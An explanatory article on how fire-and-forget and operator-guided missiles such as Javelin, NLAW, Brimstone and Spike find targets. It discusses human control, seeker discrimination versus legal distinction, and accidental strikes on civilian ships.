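# Fire-and-forget and operator-guided missiles, and how each tells military targets from civilians

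## How guided missiles find their targets, and two meanings of discrimination

A guided missile is a projectile that can change its course after launch. An unguided rocket cannot steer, so its path depends on its aim, the wind and gravity. A missile corrects its path with motion sensors, a small computer and movable fins or thrusters. Many missiles also carry a seeker, the sensor and processor in the nose that find and follow the target.

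Militaries use such missiles in two broad ways. In fire-and-forget mode, the missile guides itself to the target with no human input after launch. In fire, observe and update mode, a camera in the missile sends back a picture during the flight, and an operator can shift the point of impact, switch to another target or call off the strike. The difference matters most to civilians near the target. If a bus pulls up beside a tank while the missile is in the air, an operator has a chance to see it on the missile's camera and respond only in the second mode, and may have only a few seconds to do so.

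### From the choice of target to impact

Suppose a crew fires a missile at a warship 90 kilometres away, in waters that merchant ships also use. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the flight takes five minutes. A warship making 20 knots moves about three kilometres in that time. (These figures are illustrative and belong to no particular weapon.)

The biggest decisions come before launch, when somebody has to find the ship, track it, conclude that it is an enemy warship and judge that the missile can reach it. The person who decides need not see the target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer identifies the possible target, usually from radar. The pilot has no picture of it and uses only data such as its altitude, speed and response to electronic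 friend-or-foe signals to decide whether to attack.

Nobody makes any decisions during the boost phase, which follows launch. The motor brings the missile up to speed while onboard motion sensors hold it on a path towards a point the launch system calculated beforehand, according to *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview of homing missiles (Palumbo, 2010).

The midcourse phase then carries the missile close enough for its own seeker to find the ship. Updated information helps to allow for the three kilometres of drift. It arrives over a data link, the radio or optical-fibre connection that carries commands to the missile and, on some weapons, pictures from it. A person may still be able to intervene through this link. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the Block IV Tomahawk, a US cruise missile with a link that lets controllers send it to a different target in flight. If a missile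 has no link, people cannot change the choices they made before launch.

Then the seeker switches on, and its software selects which object in view the missile will follow. Engineers call this lock-on after launch. If a freighter is also in view, the missile may follow it instead of the warship the crew chose. Crews reduce this risk by limiting where and for how long the seeker searches. Scharre and Horowitz stress that crews launch such missiles at a specific target they have already found, and time the seeker to switch on when only that target should be in view.

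In the Second World War, German submariners fired the Wren torpedo at ships they had already located. It ran straight for 400 metres before it began homing on the sound of a ship's propellers. With a weapon of this kind, the crew chooses the target but sets only a direction and a point where the search begins. If other ships are nearby when the seeker switches on, the weapon may home on one of them instead.

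Lock-on before launch closes that gap. Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that Lockheed Martin builds with Raytheon, uses this method. The gunner places a cursor over the chosen target, and the launch unit passes the lock to the missile before it leaves the tube. At the moment of firing, the seeker is following the same object that the gunner picked. This method limits the missile's range because the seeker has to be able to detect the target from the launcher.

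The last part of the flight is terminal guidance, in which the missile steers by tracking the target itself. In the systems Palumbo describes, it begins between tens of seconds and a few seconds before impact. The seeker repeatedly measures the direction of the target. A filter turns those noisy measurements into an estimate of where the target is and how it is moving, a guidance law turns the estimate into a required change of course, and the autopilot moves the fins. One of the oldest and most common guidance laws, proportional navigation, turns the missile in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is swinging. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions, because a ship that stays on the same bearing while getting closer will hit theirs. The measurements improve as the distance shrinks, which is why Palumbo rates homing as the most accurate form of missile guidance.

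The missile steers for an aim point, a particular spot on the target, which either an operator or the seeker's software can set. How much the exact spot matters depends on the warhead. A warhead that scatters fragments can destroy an aircraft from a short distance away, while a missile that relies on direct impact must hit very close to the aim point. On a building, the aim point may determine which floor the missile enters.

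### Who steers, and who can stop the strike

A homing missile steers by what it senses. In command guidance, a gunner or computer outside the missile tracks the missile and the target and sends steering corrections by wire or radio. Many missiles use command guidance in midcourse and homing at the end.

Palumbo divides homing into three types by the source of the energy that the seeker receives. A passive seeker picks up heat or radio signals from the target, and the target cannot detect it because it emits nothing. An active seeker has its own transmitter, often a radar, and follows the echo. In semi-active homing, the missile follows the reflection of a beam from elsewhere, such as a laser on the launching aircraft or one held by a soldier on the ground, so whoever points the beam largely selects the target.

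Whether a missile uses command guidance or homing does not determine how much control a person has over it in flight. In a command-guided air-defence system, a radar and a computer may send all the steering commands without human input. A homing missile with a camera and a data link can let its operator overrule the seeker until shortly before impact.

Some weapons do not sense their targets. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation flies to a set of coordinates, regardless of what is there now. Cruise missiles often follow a route that planners load in advance, and their flights can last up to several hours, so the people responsible may have no current view of the target just before impact. Scharre and Horowitz note that those people instead base their decision on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the likely harm to civilians at that location.

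### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about automation in weapons describes humans as in, on or out of a loop, meaning some cycle of decision and action. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual definitions. A human is in the loop if the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input. A human is on the loop if the machine can carry on alone while somebody monitors it and can step in. A human is out of the loop if the machine carries on alone and nobody can step in.

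Calling Javelin "fire-and-forget" doesn't settle how much control a person has over it. Lockheed Martin advertises that the missile guides itself "without external commands", so the gunner can move off at once instead of staying exposed. A person still chooses the particular tank it attacks, but nobody can call the missile back after launch.

The gunner is in the loop for selecting a target, which is how Scharre and Horowitz classify guided weapons of this sort, but their general definition puts the gunner out of the loop for flying the missile to the target. They would see no contradiction, because they hold that such labels mean nothing unless the task is named. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counts a robotic weapon as "in the loop" if it can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Javelin needs such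 a command, although the definition is meant for unmanned robots and fits a shoulder-fired missile only loosely. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, instead considers a human who merely gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, cites Rasmussen's view in *The End of the Loop* as one sign that the concept has outlived its usefulness. He compares the problem to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. With the same car, the driver is in the loop if the process in question is driving, but on the loop if it is only keeping the distance.

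American policy classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". The category explicitly includes fire-and-forget missiles and those that lock on after launch, provided that crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker activates. The policy therefore accepts some risk that a missile will lock onto something else, such as a freighter.

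Under the same policy, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Oddly, this means that a missile nobody can stop is semi-autonomous, while Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, counts as autonomous in its automatic mode even though its operator can intervene. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted a related mismatch between its own terms and those of the policy's earlier version, which used "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons the group called "out of the loop" and for weapons with a human supervisor "on the loop".

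Horowitz had laid out the loop definitions with a co-author, but by 2025 he was ready to give them up. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) argues that loop language falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgement before the use of force. A commander authorises the force, an operator launches the missile, and both remain accountable even though neither can overrule the missile afterwards. Horowitz has a stake in the debate, since his Pentagon office rewrote the policy in 2023, but his description of the missile is accurate. It does not settle whether judgement before launch is enough, which is the central question in the dispute over meaningful human control, the contested standard for how much human judgement the use of a weapon must involve.

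### What a seeker separates and what the law separates

The word "discrimination" also confuses readers, because engineers and lawyers use it for different tasks. A reader who misses the difference may assume that an attack is lawful because the missile's seeker works well.

For an engineer, discrimination is the seeker's ability to tell a tank from a truck, a ship from a decoy, or a jet engine from a flare. The seeker relies on physical traits such as heat, shape or radar reflection. Scharre and Horowitz describe a constant race in which militaries field countermeasures to confuse enemy seekers while improving their own seekers' ability to ignore them. Some seekers combine several kinds of sensor because a decoy that imitates a ship on radar may look nothing like one in infrared. The main aim of this work is to avoid wasting the missile. Civilians may benefit too if the seeker also ignores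 fishing boats, but a seeker that can reject every flare may still fail to do that.

The legal term is distinction, which requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Whether an object is a military objective often depends on its use, which a sensor may not be able to detect. Two lorries of the same make give off the same heat and have the same outline, even if one carries shells and the other flour. A seeker that never confuses a lorry with a tank still cannot tell these two lorries apart, and a camera picture may not help much either. An attack can also fail when the attacker correctly identifies the lorry carrying shells but the seeker follows the one behind it.

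For some targets the two tasks are nearly the same. A frigate can be recognized by its shape, and in a war between navies that mostly settles its legal status. Horowitz, who defends autonomous weapons, accordingly finds it easier to imagine algorithms that accurately target enemy ships or planes than ones that judge whether an individual human is a combatant. Human Rights Watch, a leading opponent, agrees that people are the harder case. Its main example is telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires a soldier to understand the intentions behind a person's actions. The group held that a robot could not do this, but the example alone doesn't show that no future machine could.

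Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Applying the rule requires someone to estimate who is near the target and what destroying it is worth. A seeker that follows a tank measures neither. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, held that the law of armed conflict makes the last person in the chain that delivers the weapon responsible for this final weighing. With Javelin, that person is the gunner, who makes the last assessment before firing. If the bus arrives afterwards, the assessment is out of date and nobody can act on a new one. If an operator can still intervene, the question is whether there is a legal duty to cancel the attack.

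The loop labels leave three things unclear: who chose the particular object to strike, who can still change or stop the strike, and what happens if nobody acts.

With Javelin, the gunner chooses the target, nobody can change it after launch, and the missile strikes the tank if nobody intervenes. In the warship example, the crew chose a ship, but the seeker's software makes the final selection. Without a data link, nobody can correct that selection, and the missile goes for whatever it has locked on to. A Block IV Tomahawk flies on to its programmed target unless a controller redirects it. With semi-active laser homing, somebody has to keep the beam on the target until impact. If that person stops, the weapon loses the target and will probably miss, although it still comes down somewhere. If a missile has a data link and the link fails, the operator may want to intervene but be unable to.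 What the missile does then depends on a setting that somebody chose before launch.

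## Fire-and-forget: how it works, why it was built and where it fails

Fire-and-forget means that nobody guides the missile after launch. These missiles reach their targets by at least three methods, which fail in different ways. NLAW, a short-range anti-tank weapon, has no seeker and flies a path its computer calculated before launch. Javelin follows the image of one object that the gunner marked. A radar anti-ship missile flies to an area of sea, switches on its seeker there and heads for a ship that its software selects. Arguments about whether fire-and-forget weapons endanger civilians often apply to only one of these methods.

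### A path worked out before launch

An NLAW gunner keeps the sight on a moving vehicle, typically for three to five seconds, while the weapon measures how fast the sight is turning. Its software assumes the vehicle will keep moving in the same way and calculates a curved path to meet it. The missile flies that path using only motion sensors, and neither it nor the gunner tracks the target after launch. Engineers call this method predicted line of sight.

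In an illustrative case, a lorry crosses at 10 metres a second, 400 metres from the gunner. To follow it, the sight has to turn at 10/400 = 0.025 radians a second, or about 1.4 degrees a second. A missile averaging 200 metres a second takes two seconds to cover the distance, so it has to arrive 20 metres ahead of where the lorry was at launch. If the lorry stopped dead at the moment of firing, the missile would pass 20 metres in front of it. Small errors in the aim or the measured turning rate also grow with every second of flight, so the method suits only short ranges and targets that can't swerve much.

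A missile without a seeker cannot home in on the wrong vehicle. Smoke, heat decoys, jammers and the warm engine of a passing bus do not affect its course. The bus is in danger only if it is on the missile's path or near the explosion. Some of these weapons carry a proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead when an object comes close but does not steer the missile.

### A picture to follow

Javelin tracks its target by comparing pictures. The gunner first searches with the thermal sight in the launch unit, then switches to 12-times magnification to identify a vehicle. The US Army trains its gunners to recognise types of vehicle from a rough outline. Next, the display changes to the view from the missile's seeker, which is still in the launch tube, and the gunner fits a frame around the target. The gunner then pulls the second trigger to lock the seeker onto whatever is inside the frame, and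 the missile launches after a short delay.

The seeker's infrared detector is a grid of 64 by 64 elements, so each picture has 4,096 points, fewer than a thumbnail on a web page. The tracking software stores the part of the picture inside the gunner's frame as its reference. When the next picture arrives, the software finds the region that best matches the reference in appearance, shape and movement, then measures how far that region is from the aim point. The autopilot moves the four tail fins to correct for that distance. The software then uses the region it just found as the reference for the next picture.

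The software has to keep replacing the reference because the view of the target changes so much. Against a tank, Javelin normally climbs as high as 150 metres and dives on the roof, where the armour is thinnest, so a target first seen from the side is later seen from above. In the last phase, the software also selects the point of impact on the vehicle.

Javelin's software tracks a target by matching each image with the one before, so it would follow a bus just as well as a tank if the gunner framed it. This makes Javelin more flexible than a missile that searches for tanks. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers fired it mostly at weapon crews, buildings and light vehicles. It also means that the gunner alone must tell soldiers from civilians, before launch.

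The tracker can still follow the wrong object. If smoke hides the target or another hot vehicle passes close to it, software of this type may take the wrong region as its new reference and base every later match on that mistake. The scene can also change during the flight. The seeker carries enough coolant for about 19 seconds of flight, in which a bus travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 190 metres.

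### An area to search

Anti-ship missiles often fly well past the horizon, too far for the seeker to lock on before launch, so the crew gives the missile a place to search. The seeker switches on near that place, sweeps an arc of sea with radar and sorts the echoes by criteria preset by its makers or the crew. These might be the strength of an echo, its distance from the target's expected position or its similarity to a stored signature. The missile then homes on the echo that fits best.

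If the best fit is a freighter instead of the warship the crew chose, the seeker can work perfectly, hold a steady lock and guide the missile accurately to a ship that nobody meant to attack. This is a different kind of error from a Javelin losing its target.

The original version of Brimstone, a British missile for fast jets, could search in the same way on land. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, planners programmed it with a "kill box", an area in which it would look for vehicles and strike them. The crew did not need to see the vehicles.

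### Why armed forces wanted it

Javelin's predecessor in American service, the Dragon, trailed a wire, and its gunner had to guide it all the way to the target. Anyone who saw the launch knew roughly where the gunner was and that he would stay there for some seconds. A Javelin gunner can take cover or reload as soon as he fires. A small charge also pushes the missile clear of the tube before the main motor lights, which makes the launch position harder to spot.

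Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* traces Brimstone to the Cold War, when NATO wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of Warsaw Pact armoured vehicles an hour. Brimstone grew from Hellfire, an American laser-guided missile that required somebody to hold a beam on the target until impact. A laser can mark only one target at a time, so if each flight lasts 20 seconds, a single crew needs at least eight minutes to guide 24 missiles to 24 tanks, and stays within reach of enemy air defences throughout. Missiles that find their own targets can fly together and arrive within seconds of one another.

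The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted an autonomous seeker so that neither the pilot nor a soldier on the ground would have to keep a laser on the tank. The crew could then focus on flying, avoiding missiles or finding the next target. Radar also works through smoke, fog and battlefield dust, which can block a laser.

Resistance to jamming was another reason to build fire-and-forget missiles. A missile that takes no commands in flight has no command link for an enemy to disrupt, though decoys and jammers can still affect a seeker. NLAW has neither a link nor a seeker, so it avoids both problems, but its range is shorter as a result.

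All these advantages go to the shooter. Civilians might benefit indirectly, because a gunner who expects to escape after firing may be willing to spend longer identifying the target. But a gunner under fire could equally well shoot sooner and leave.

### Three ships that searching missiles hit by mistake

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, two Argentine Exocet missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned. Twelve men died and the ship later sank. The Argentine aircraft had fired at a British group built around two aircraft carriers. When Tam Dalyell, a member of Parliament, later asked how the navy had deflected missiles aimed at the carrier HMS *Hermes* onto the merchant ship, Peter Blaker, a defence minister, replied that the fleet had fired chaff, a cloud of metal strips that gives false radar echoes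 (Hansard, 1983). He said the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and had locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area.

Blaker did not say that the chaff caused the switch, but his answer is consistent with that explanation. If it did, the chaff that saved the carriers also helped send the missiles into a ship with far less protection, a result no one on either side chose.

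A radar echo can reveal the size, position and movement of a large metal object. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was 212 metres long, not much shorter than *Hermes*, and her echo could not show that she was a merchant ship or what she carried. Hansard (1982) records that she sank with three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters, as well as ammunition and stores, and that eight Sea Harriers had flown off her before the attack. An Argentine commander who knew all this could have made a strong case for attacking her deliberately. The missiles missed the ships they were meant to find, and it was luck that the ship they hit was probably a lawful target.

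On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a target hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the *Jag Vivek*, an Indian freighter with no military cargo. The missile carried no explosive, but it killed a member of the crew. Deseret News (1988) quotes the Navy's explanation that the missile had passed near enough to the freighter's path for its seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target".

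The Navy said the ship was in waters it had closed to traffic, with a warning issued four days earlier. Her captain, P. M. Mirchandani, disagreed. He said the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear of the danger area (Los Angeles Times, *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, 1988). A Navy spokesman promised to investigate that claim. These early accounts differ even on the ship's length, which Deseret News gives as 250 feet and the Los Angeles Times as 550.

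Whoever was right, neither the closure notice nor the radio conversation could have shown up on the seeker's radar. The hulk and the freighter were both large objects on the water, and the pilot could not have told them apart by eye because he launched from beyond visual range of both. Hitting the right ship depended on the sea around the hulk being empty, and the Navy said that it normally surveyed the area before firing. Such a survey goes out of date even while the missile is in flight. At the 684 miles an hour and 65-mile range that the Los Angeles Times gives for Harpoon, a flight can last nearly six minutes, and a freighter making 12 knots moves about two kilometres in that time.

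The usual safeguard is to time the seeker's activation so that only the intended target is in view. That safeguard failed here in peacetime, on a test range run by the Navy.

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese corvette in harbour accidentally launched the third missile, a supersonic anti-ship Hsiung Feng III, before an exercise. The missile had no real target. It went through the stern of a fishing boat, the *Hsiang Li Sheng*, in the Taiwan Strait, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three others. Pan (2016) reported in *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* that the warhead did not explode.

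According to Taipei Times (2016), the defence ministry's investigation found a chain of human errors. A petty officer was rehearsing the launch procedure alone because his supervisor had left the room. The drill called for the simulated launch of one missile, but the supervisor thought all four had to be ready. Only two of the four had safety devices fitted, yet the petty officer connected the plugs that carry the launch order to all four. He then hit the launch button by accident. The ministry added that the exercise should not have been scheduled, because the ship's commander had been in the post for less than the required three months. Prosecutors charged the petty officer with negligence resulting in death and two of his superiors with neglect of duty. In a statement from the Ministry of National Defense (2018), the navy said that all levels of command had admitted the mistake and that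 1 July was now its annual "Review Day".

Those findings explain the launch but not why the missile hit a fishing boat. The best evidence on that comes from an anonymous ministry source, who told Defense News (2016) that the petty officer had entered a simulated target 40 nautical miles to the northwest. If so, the missile flew towards a warship that did not exist, and its seeker probably locked on to the boat because the boat was there. Radar cannot detect that a target is simulated or that the country is at peace. The source was impressed that the missile had found a small carbon-fibre boat, which reflects little radar energy, and said that "the missile did its job", which is hard to dispute as a judgement of the engineering.

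Three accidents over 34 years show that such a missile can hit the wrong ship without any fault in its seeker. The accidents can't be used to estimate how often these missiles go astray, because nobody has published a count of all the launches.

### How Brimstone got a second seeker

On land, the same problem kept the RAF from using Brimstone, a missile it had already bought. CSIS traces the missile to a 1982 requirement for an autonomous, all-weather weapon that aircraft could fire from a distance. The government chose a design in 1988, cancelled it in 1990 as the Cold War ended, and revived it in 1992 after the Gulf War had shown the value of such missiles. Brimstone entered service in March 2005, about four years late.

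Its seeker was a radar working at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about three millimetres. Waves this short give a fairly detailed image, which software compared with the kinds of vehicle the missile was supposed to attack. Crews could designate a target before release (direct mode) or send the missile to search an area called a kill box for targets beyond their line of sight (indirect mode). Planners could keep the box away from friendly troops, and a missile that found no target inside it would destroy itself.

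Under the Pentagon's 2023 definitions, a Brimstone sent at a tank column that the crew has located would count as semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank in a set search area seems to qualify as autonomous. Britain isn't bound by these definitions, but they distinguish two uses of the missile that the term "fire-and-forget" covers.

By 2005 the RAF was fighting insurgents, not tank columns. According to Defense Media Network, the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, now required a person to watch the attack until impact. A self-guiding radar missile could not meet that requirement. The article gives the example of a school bus full of children, which it says has much the same microwave signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. It gives no measurements, and the comparison is probably exaggerated, because a bus is much longer than a pickup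 and CSIS says the seeker produces high-resolution images. Even so, no radar could tell a pickup carrying insurgents from an identical one carrying civilians, just as it could not tell the lorry carrying shells from the one carrying flour.

Defense Update, a trade publication, makes nearly the opposite complaint: a missile like this cannot attack a "red pickup truck" suspected of carrying rockets, because the truck rarely matches any "target file" in the missile's memory. Both complaints can be true, depending on how broadly the makers define the file. If the definition is narrow, the missile won't attack the insurgents' truck, but if it is broad, the missile may attack any truck in the search area, and the chance that it picks a military one depends on what else is on the road. Neither setting lets a crew attack the red truck and spare an otherwise identical white one behind it.

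In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent operational requirement, a fast-track request for equipment that troops need in a current war. The RAF wanted better software and a second seeker that would home on reflected laser light, so that a person could mark the exact vehicle. Air Chief Marshal Glenn Torpy, the head of the RAF, gave the first official confirmation on 23 June 2008, FlightGlobal reported. He spoke only of "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment", and the defence ministry declined to give details. FlightGlobal itself described the purpose as a "man-in-the-loop" function to reduce mistaken targeting and harm to bystanders. It also noted that fire-and-forget had made the missile a problem for planners ever since it entered service. This supports Defense Media Network's account, although neither outlet quotes the rules.

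Engineers fitted the laser seeker into the nose alongside the radar and converted some 300 existing missiles. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service in December 2008, and the RAF first fired Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009. The change, which gave a person back some control, added roughly £10 million to a programme that had already cost about £370 million.

The manufacturer now offers three modes. As MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) describes them, the missile can use:

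- the laser alone, for stationary targets that reflect little radar energy;
- the laser and radar together, for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings;
- fire-and-forget, for attacks on several targets at once.

The combined mode is useful because a crew may struggle to hold a laser beam on a speeding vehicle among other traffic. In an October 2013 test described by CSIS, a person with the laser chose a vehicle moving at 70 miles an hour. A later version of the missile used the laser to acquire the vehicle, then switched to radar for the last part of the flight. Neither MBDA nor CSIS says whether the crew could still have diverted the missile after the switch. If not, somebody may watch until impact, as the rules require, but be unable to intervene at the end.

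Brimstone earned its reputation largely in the 2011 war in Libya. Defense Media Network reports that British aircraft fired more than 120, with a success rate of 98 percent. Air Chief Marshal Stephen Dalton, then head of the RAF, told members of Parliament that the missile had done exactly what the service expected. These are an air force's figures for its own weapon, and they count missiles that worked as intended. A missile that accurately hit the wrong pickup would count as a success unless someone later discovered the mistake. Most of the record is also little evidence of how well fire-and-forget works, because until September 2011 crews had fired the missile singly and with laser guidance.

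The exception came near Sebha in southern Libya on 15 September 2011. Tornado jets found a large concentration of armoured vehicles and fired about two dozen Brimstone missiles in one salvo, each using its radar to attack a separate target. It was the first time anyone had used Brimstone that way in combat. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the British account suggested that the missiles had probably destroyed or damaged others. According to CSIS, which relied on defence ministry reports, there was no reported harm to civilians or their property.

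Defense Media Network states that fire-and-forget is "no longer acceptable" on today's battlefields, but describes this attack with approval a few paragraphs later. The two passages are easier to reconcile if the objection is to using fire-and-forget where the radar might select civilian vehicles. At Sebha, the crews had located a group of armoured vehicles, which the radar was designed to recognise. On an Afghan road, almost any vehicle it found might have been civilian.

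### Whether fire-and-forget is less discriminating

Critics tend to blame fire-and-forget as a whole. Defense Update calls it a burden in urban fighting because it lacks human judgement and control. Kosan, a US Air Force major, made a narrower argument in *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets* (2001), before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He warned that future autonomous weapons might increase the risk to civilians when aircraft attacked mobile targets from a distance. His main example was Kosovo in 1999, where NATO had trouble striking Serbian forces that mixed with refugees. He accepted that autonomous weapons had done well against fixed targets, and he counted bombs that steer by satellite to set coordinates as autonomous.

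The charge applies to missiles that search for their own targets. Their software selects the object to hit after the last person has looked, using physical traits that civilian objects may share. Avoiding civilian objects therefore depends on how well the crew knows what is in the search area. That knowledge seems to have been good at Sebha, but it was wrong off Hawaii despite advance warnings and a closed range.

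It applies less well to Javelin. The gunner picks one object, and if the tracker works, the missile hits that object. A laser-guided missile also depends on somebody choosing correctly. Javelin's disadvantage comes after launch, when nobody can respond if the tracker slips off the target, if civilians arrive, or if the gunner realises that the "fighter" carrying a launcher is a man with a length of pipe.

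Even that disadvantage nearly disappears with NLAW. The flight in the lorry example lasts two seconds, so an operator with a camera and a data link would have less than that to notice a bus, understand what it meant and send a command. The greater danger to people nearby is that the missile misses and explodes somewhere else.

The general claim therefore fails to separate two faults. Only searching missiles can choose a target that no person chose. Nobody can correct any of the three kinds in flight, and this matters more the longer the flight, which ranges from a couple of seconds for NLAW to several minutes for an anti-ship missile. A missile that an operator can redirect addresses this second fault, provided that the operator sees enough in time. Kosan favoured such weapons but did not assume that the operator would. He judged that those the US Air Force already had could reduce harm to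 civilians only to a limited extent.

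## Fire, observe and update: how an operator guides a missile in flight

To correct a missile in flight, an operator has to see what it is heading for and send it commands. In fire, observe and update mode, the operator does this through the missile's camera and data link. The main example is Spike, a family of missiles from the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems. It includes Spike LR2, which weighs about 13 kilograms and suits infantry, and Spike NLOS ("non-line-of-sight"), which weighs about 70 kilograms and can fly 32 kilometres from a ground launcher.

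Most public information about Spike comes from Rafael, the companies that help sell it and the armies that have bought it. They describe the controls in some detail but publish little about how well crews use them in combat.

### One missile, several modes

EuroSpike's *Spike LR2* lists four modes for the infantry version of the missile, which EuroSpike markets in Europe. Fire-and-forget works much as it does on Javelin. In "Fire & Observe/Update", the gunner watches the camera picture and can correct the course, pick another target or abort. "Fire to Coordinate" sends the missile towards a map position, for targets that the gunner cannot see. The document does not explain the fourth mode, "Manual Mode". In the larger Spike ER2's "Fire and Steer" mode, according to EuroSpike, the operator launches without a lock and then steers the missile towards the target by hand.

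Because one missile offers all these modes, you cannot tell from the model how much control a person had over a particular shot. Urich (2009), in an item for the Israel Defense Forces, introduced a new version of Spike NLOS as "a fire-and-forget missile" and then praised the operator's ability to divert it in flight to avoid harming innocent people. Both descriptions are accurate, but they cannot both apply to the same shot.

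France's Akeron MP, which MBDA builds and formerly called MMP, works in a similar way. It has an optical-fibre link, and its gunner can either let it home on its own or stay in control.

### From launch to impact

Suppose a gunner wants to hit a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, parked four kilometres away at the edge of a village. EuroSpike gives the Spike LR2 missile's speed as 130 to 180 metres a second. At 150 metres a second, the missile would take about 27 seconds to reach the truck.

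A gunner who can see the pickup locks the missile onto it before firing. Army Guide's *Spike-LR*, a trade directory's entry on an earlier model, describes the steps. The gunner finds the target through a day sight with tenfold magnification or a thermal sight, and lays the cross-hairs on the chosen point. The gunner then activates the missile, locks its tracker onto the target and presses the fire button. The missile will then hit the pickup even if the gunner does nothing more.

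If a hill hides the pickup, somebody else has to find it first. Shephard Media's *Spike and Skylite B team up to demonstrate real-time closure of sensor-to-shooter* describes how Rafael demonstrated this in South America with a small drone. The drone located the target and calculated its coordinates. Rafael's mission software received them and immediately assigned the target to a Spike gunner. The team did this twice, and both missiles hit from about 7.5 kilometres away.

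A missile that starts this way flies towards a location before it has a target. According to Hughes in *Rafael unveils sixth-generation Spike NLOS*, the missile uses motion sensors to fly the middle part of its route towards coordinates its crew has received. The operator then has to find the pickup in the camera picture before the tracker can follow it. If the pickup has driven off and a similar one is parked nearby, the operator may choose the wrong truck, just as a searching anti-ship missile's seeker may lock onto the wrong ship.

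The picture comes from a daylight or thermal camera. Spike LR2 sends it back along an optical fibre that unreels behind the missile, while Spike NLOS uses an encrypted radio link. The mid-sized Spike ER2 can use either. EuroSpike's *Spike ER2* gives the missile's range as 10 kilometres with fibre and 16 with radio.

Like Javelin, Spike usually climbs and then dives. Moshe Cohen, a Rafael consultant, told Flight International that the high path lets the sensor show the target area before impact, so the gunner can "change targets, according to the evolving situation". A gunner at ground level might see only the front of the pickup, while the missile's camera, looking down, could reveal a family sitting behind the wall next to it.

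The operator can now leave the aim point alone, move it a few metres or choose another target. On a building, a move of a few metres may shift the explosion from a crowded room to an empty one. To make the change, the operator marks a new point in the picture and the tracker follows the object there. If the tracker slips from the pickup onto a passing car, a Spike operator who notices can put it back. Javelin's tracker works on a similar principle, but its gunner cannot correct such a slip.

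The last option is to call off the attack. The operator of a Spike NLOS can "disarm or abort the mission in flight", according to Army Technology, a trade website. Disarming the warhead prevents the explosion, but a heavy missile flying at high speed can still kill. The Harpoon that killed a sailor on the *Jag Vivek* carried no explosive. To avoid hurting anyone, the operator therefore also needs an empty place to crash the missile and enough time to turn it.

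### Who steers at the end

Published accounts seem to disagree about what the operator does in the final seconds. Think Defence, a British website about military equipment, writes that the operator "flies the missile onto the target". Defense Update writes that Tamuz, the Israeli name for Spike NLOS, guides itself after launch while the operator watches and can correct it. *Army Fires Spike NLOS in Poland* (Bazinet, 2025), a US Army article, also describes the missile as having "automatic self-guidance".

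This is partly because the missile changed. Think Defence says that operators guided the early versions by hand with a daylight television camera, but current ones have a "semi-automatic" seeker. The operator now normally decides where the missile should go, and the tracker steers it there. Rafael has continued in this direction, advertising a "smart target tracker" with artificial intelligence features when it announced Spike LR II, The Jerusalem Post reported.

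It makes sense to leave the steering to a machine because it reacts faster than a person. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen. At 150 metres a second, the missile covers nearly 40 metres in that time, and any delay in the link adds to the distance. An operator steering by hand close to the target would always be correcting for a position the missile had already left. The tracker measures the error many times a second, without any link delay.

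First-person-view drones show how hard it is to steer by hand. A pilot flies these small aircraft into a target while watching through the drone's camera. Experts from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found that only about one in five of these drones in Ukraine reached a target, according to Army Technology. They blamed the skill that pilots need, poor manufacturing and electronic jamming. The figure does not separate these causes, so it does not show how much a tracker would help.

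When a tracker steers the missile, the operator becomes a supervisor. Once the tracker has locked on to an object, the missile will hit it unless the operator intervenes. If the operator is distracted for the last ten seconds, the attack ends as it would have in fire-and-forget mode.

### Why armies wanted a picture from the missile

Defense Update says the Israeli artillery first used Tamuz to destroy enemy armour before it reached the front. During years of fighting in Lebanon, the army adapted the missile to attack targets that appeared only briefly. Although Israel did not build Tamuz to protect civilians, its camera turned out to be useful for checking who was near a target.

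Operator guidance lets the launcher stay out of sight. A Spike gunner can fire from behind a hill and inspect the far side through the missile's camera. Lockheed Martin's *MFC TSM Spike NLOS Fast Facts* (2020), a leaflet from Rafael's American partner, also promotes the missile's use for reconnaissance on the way to the target, so even a cancelled strike might produce useful information.

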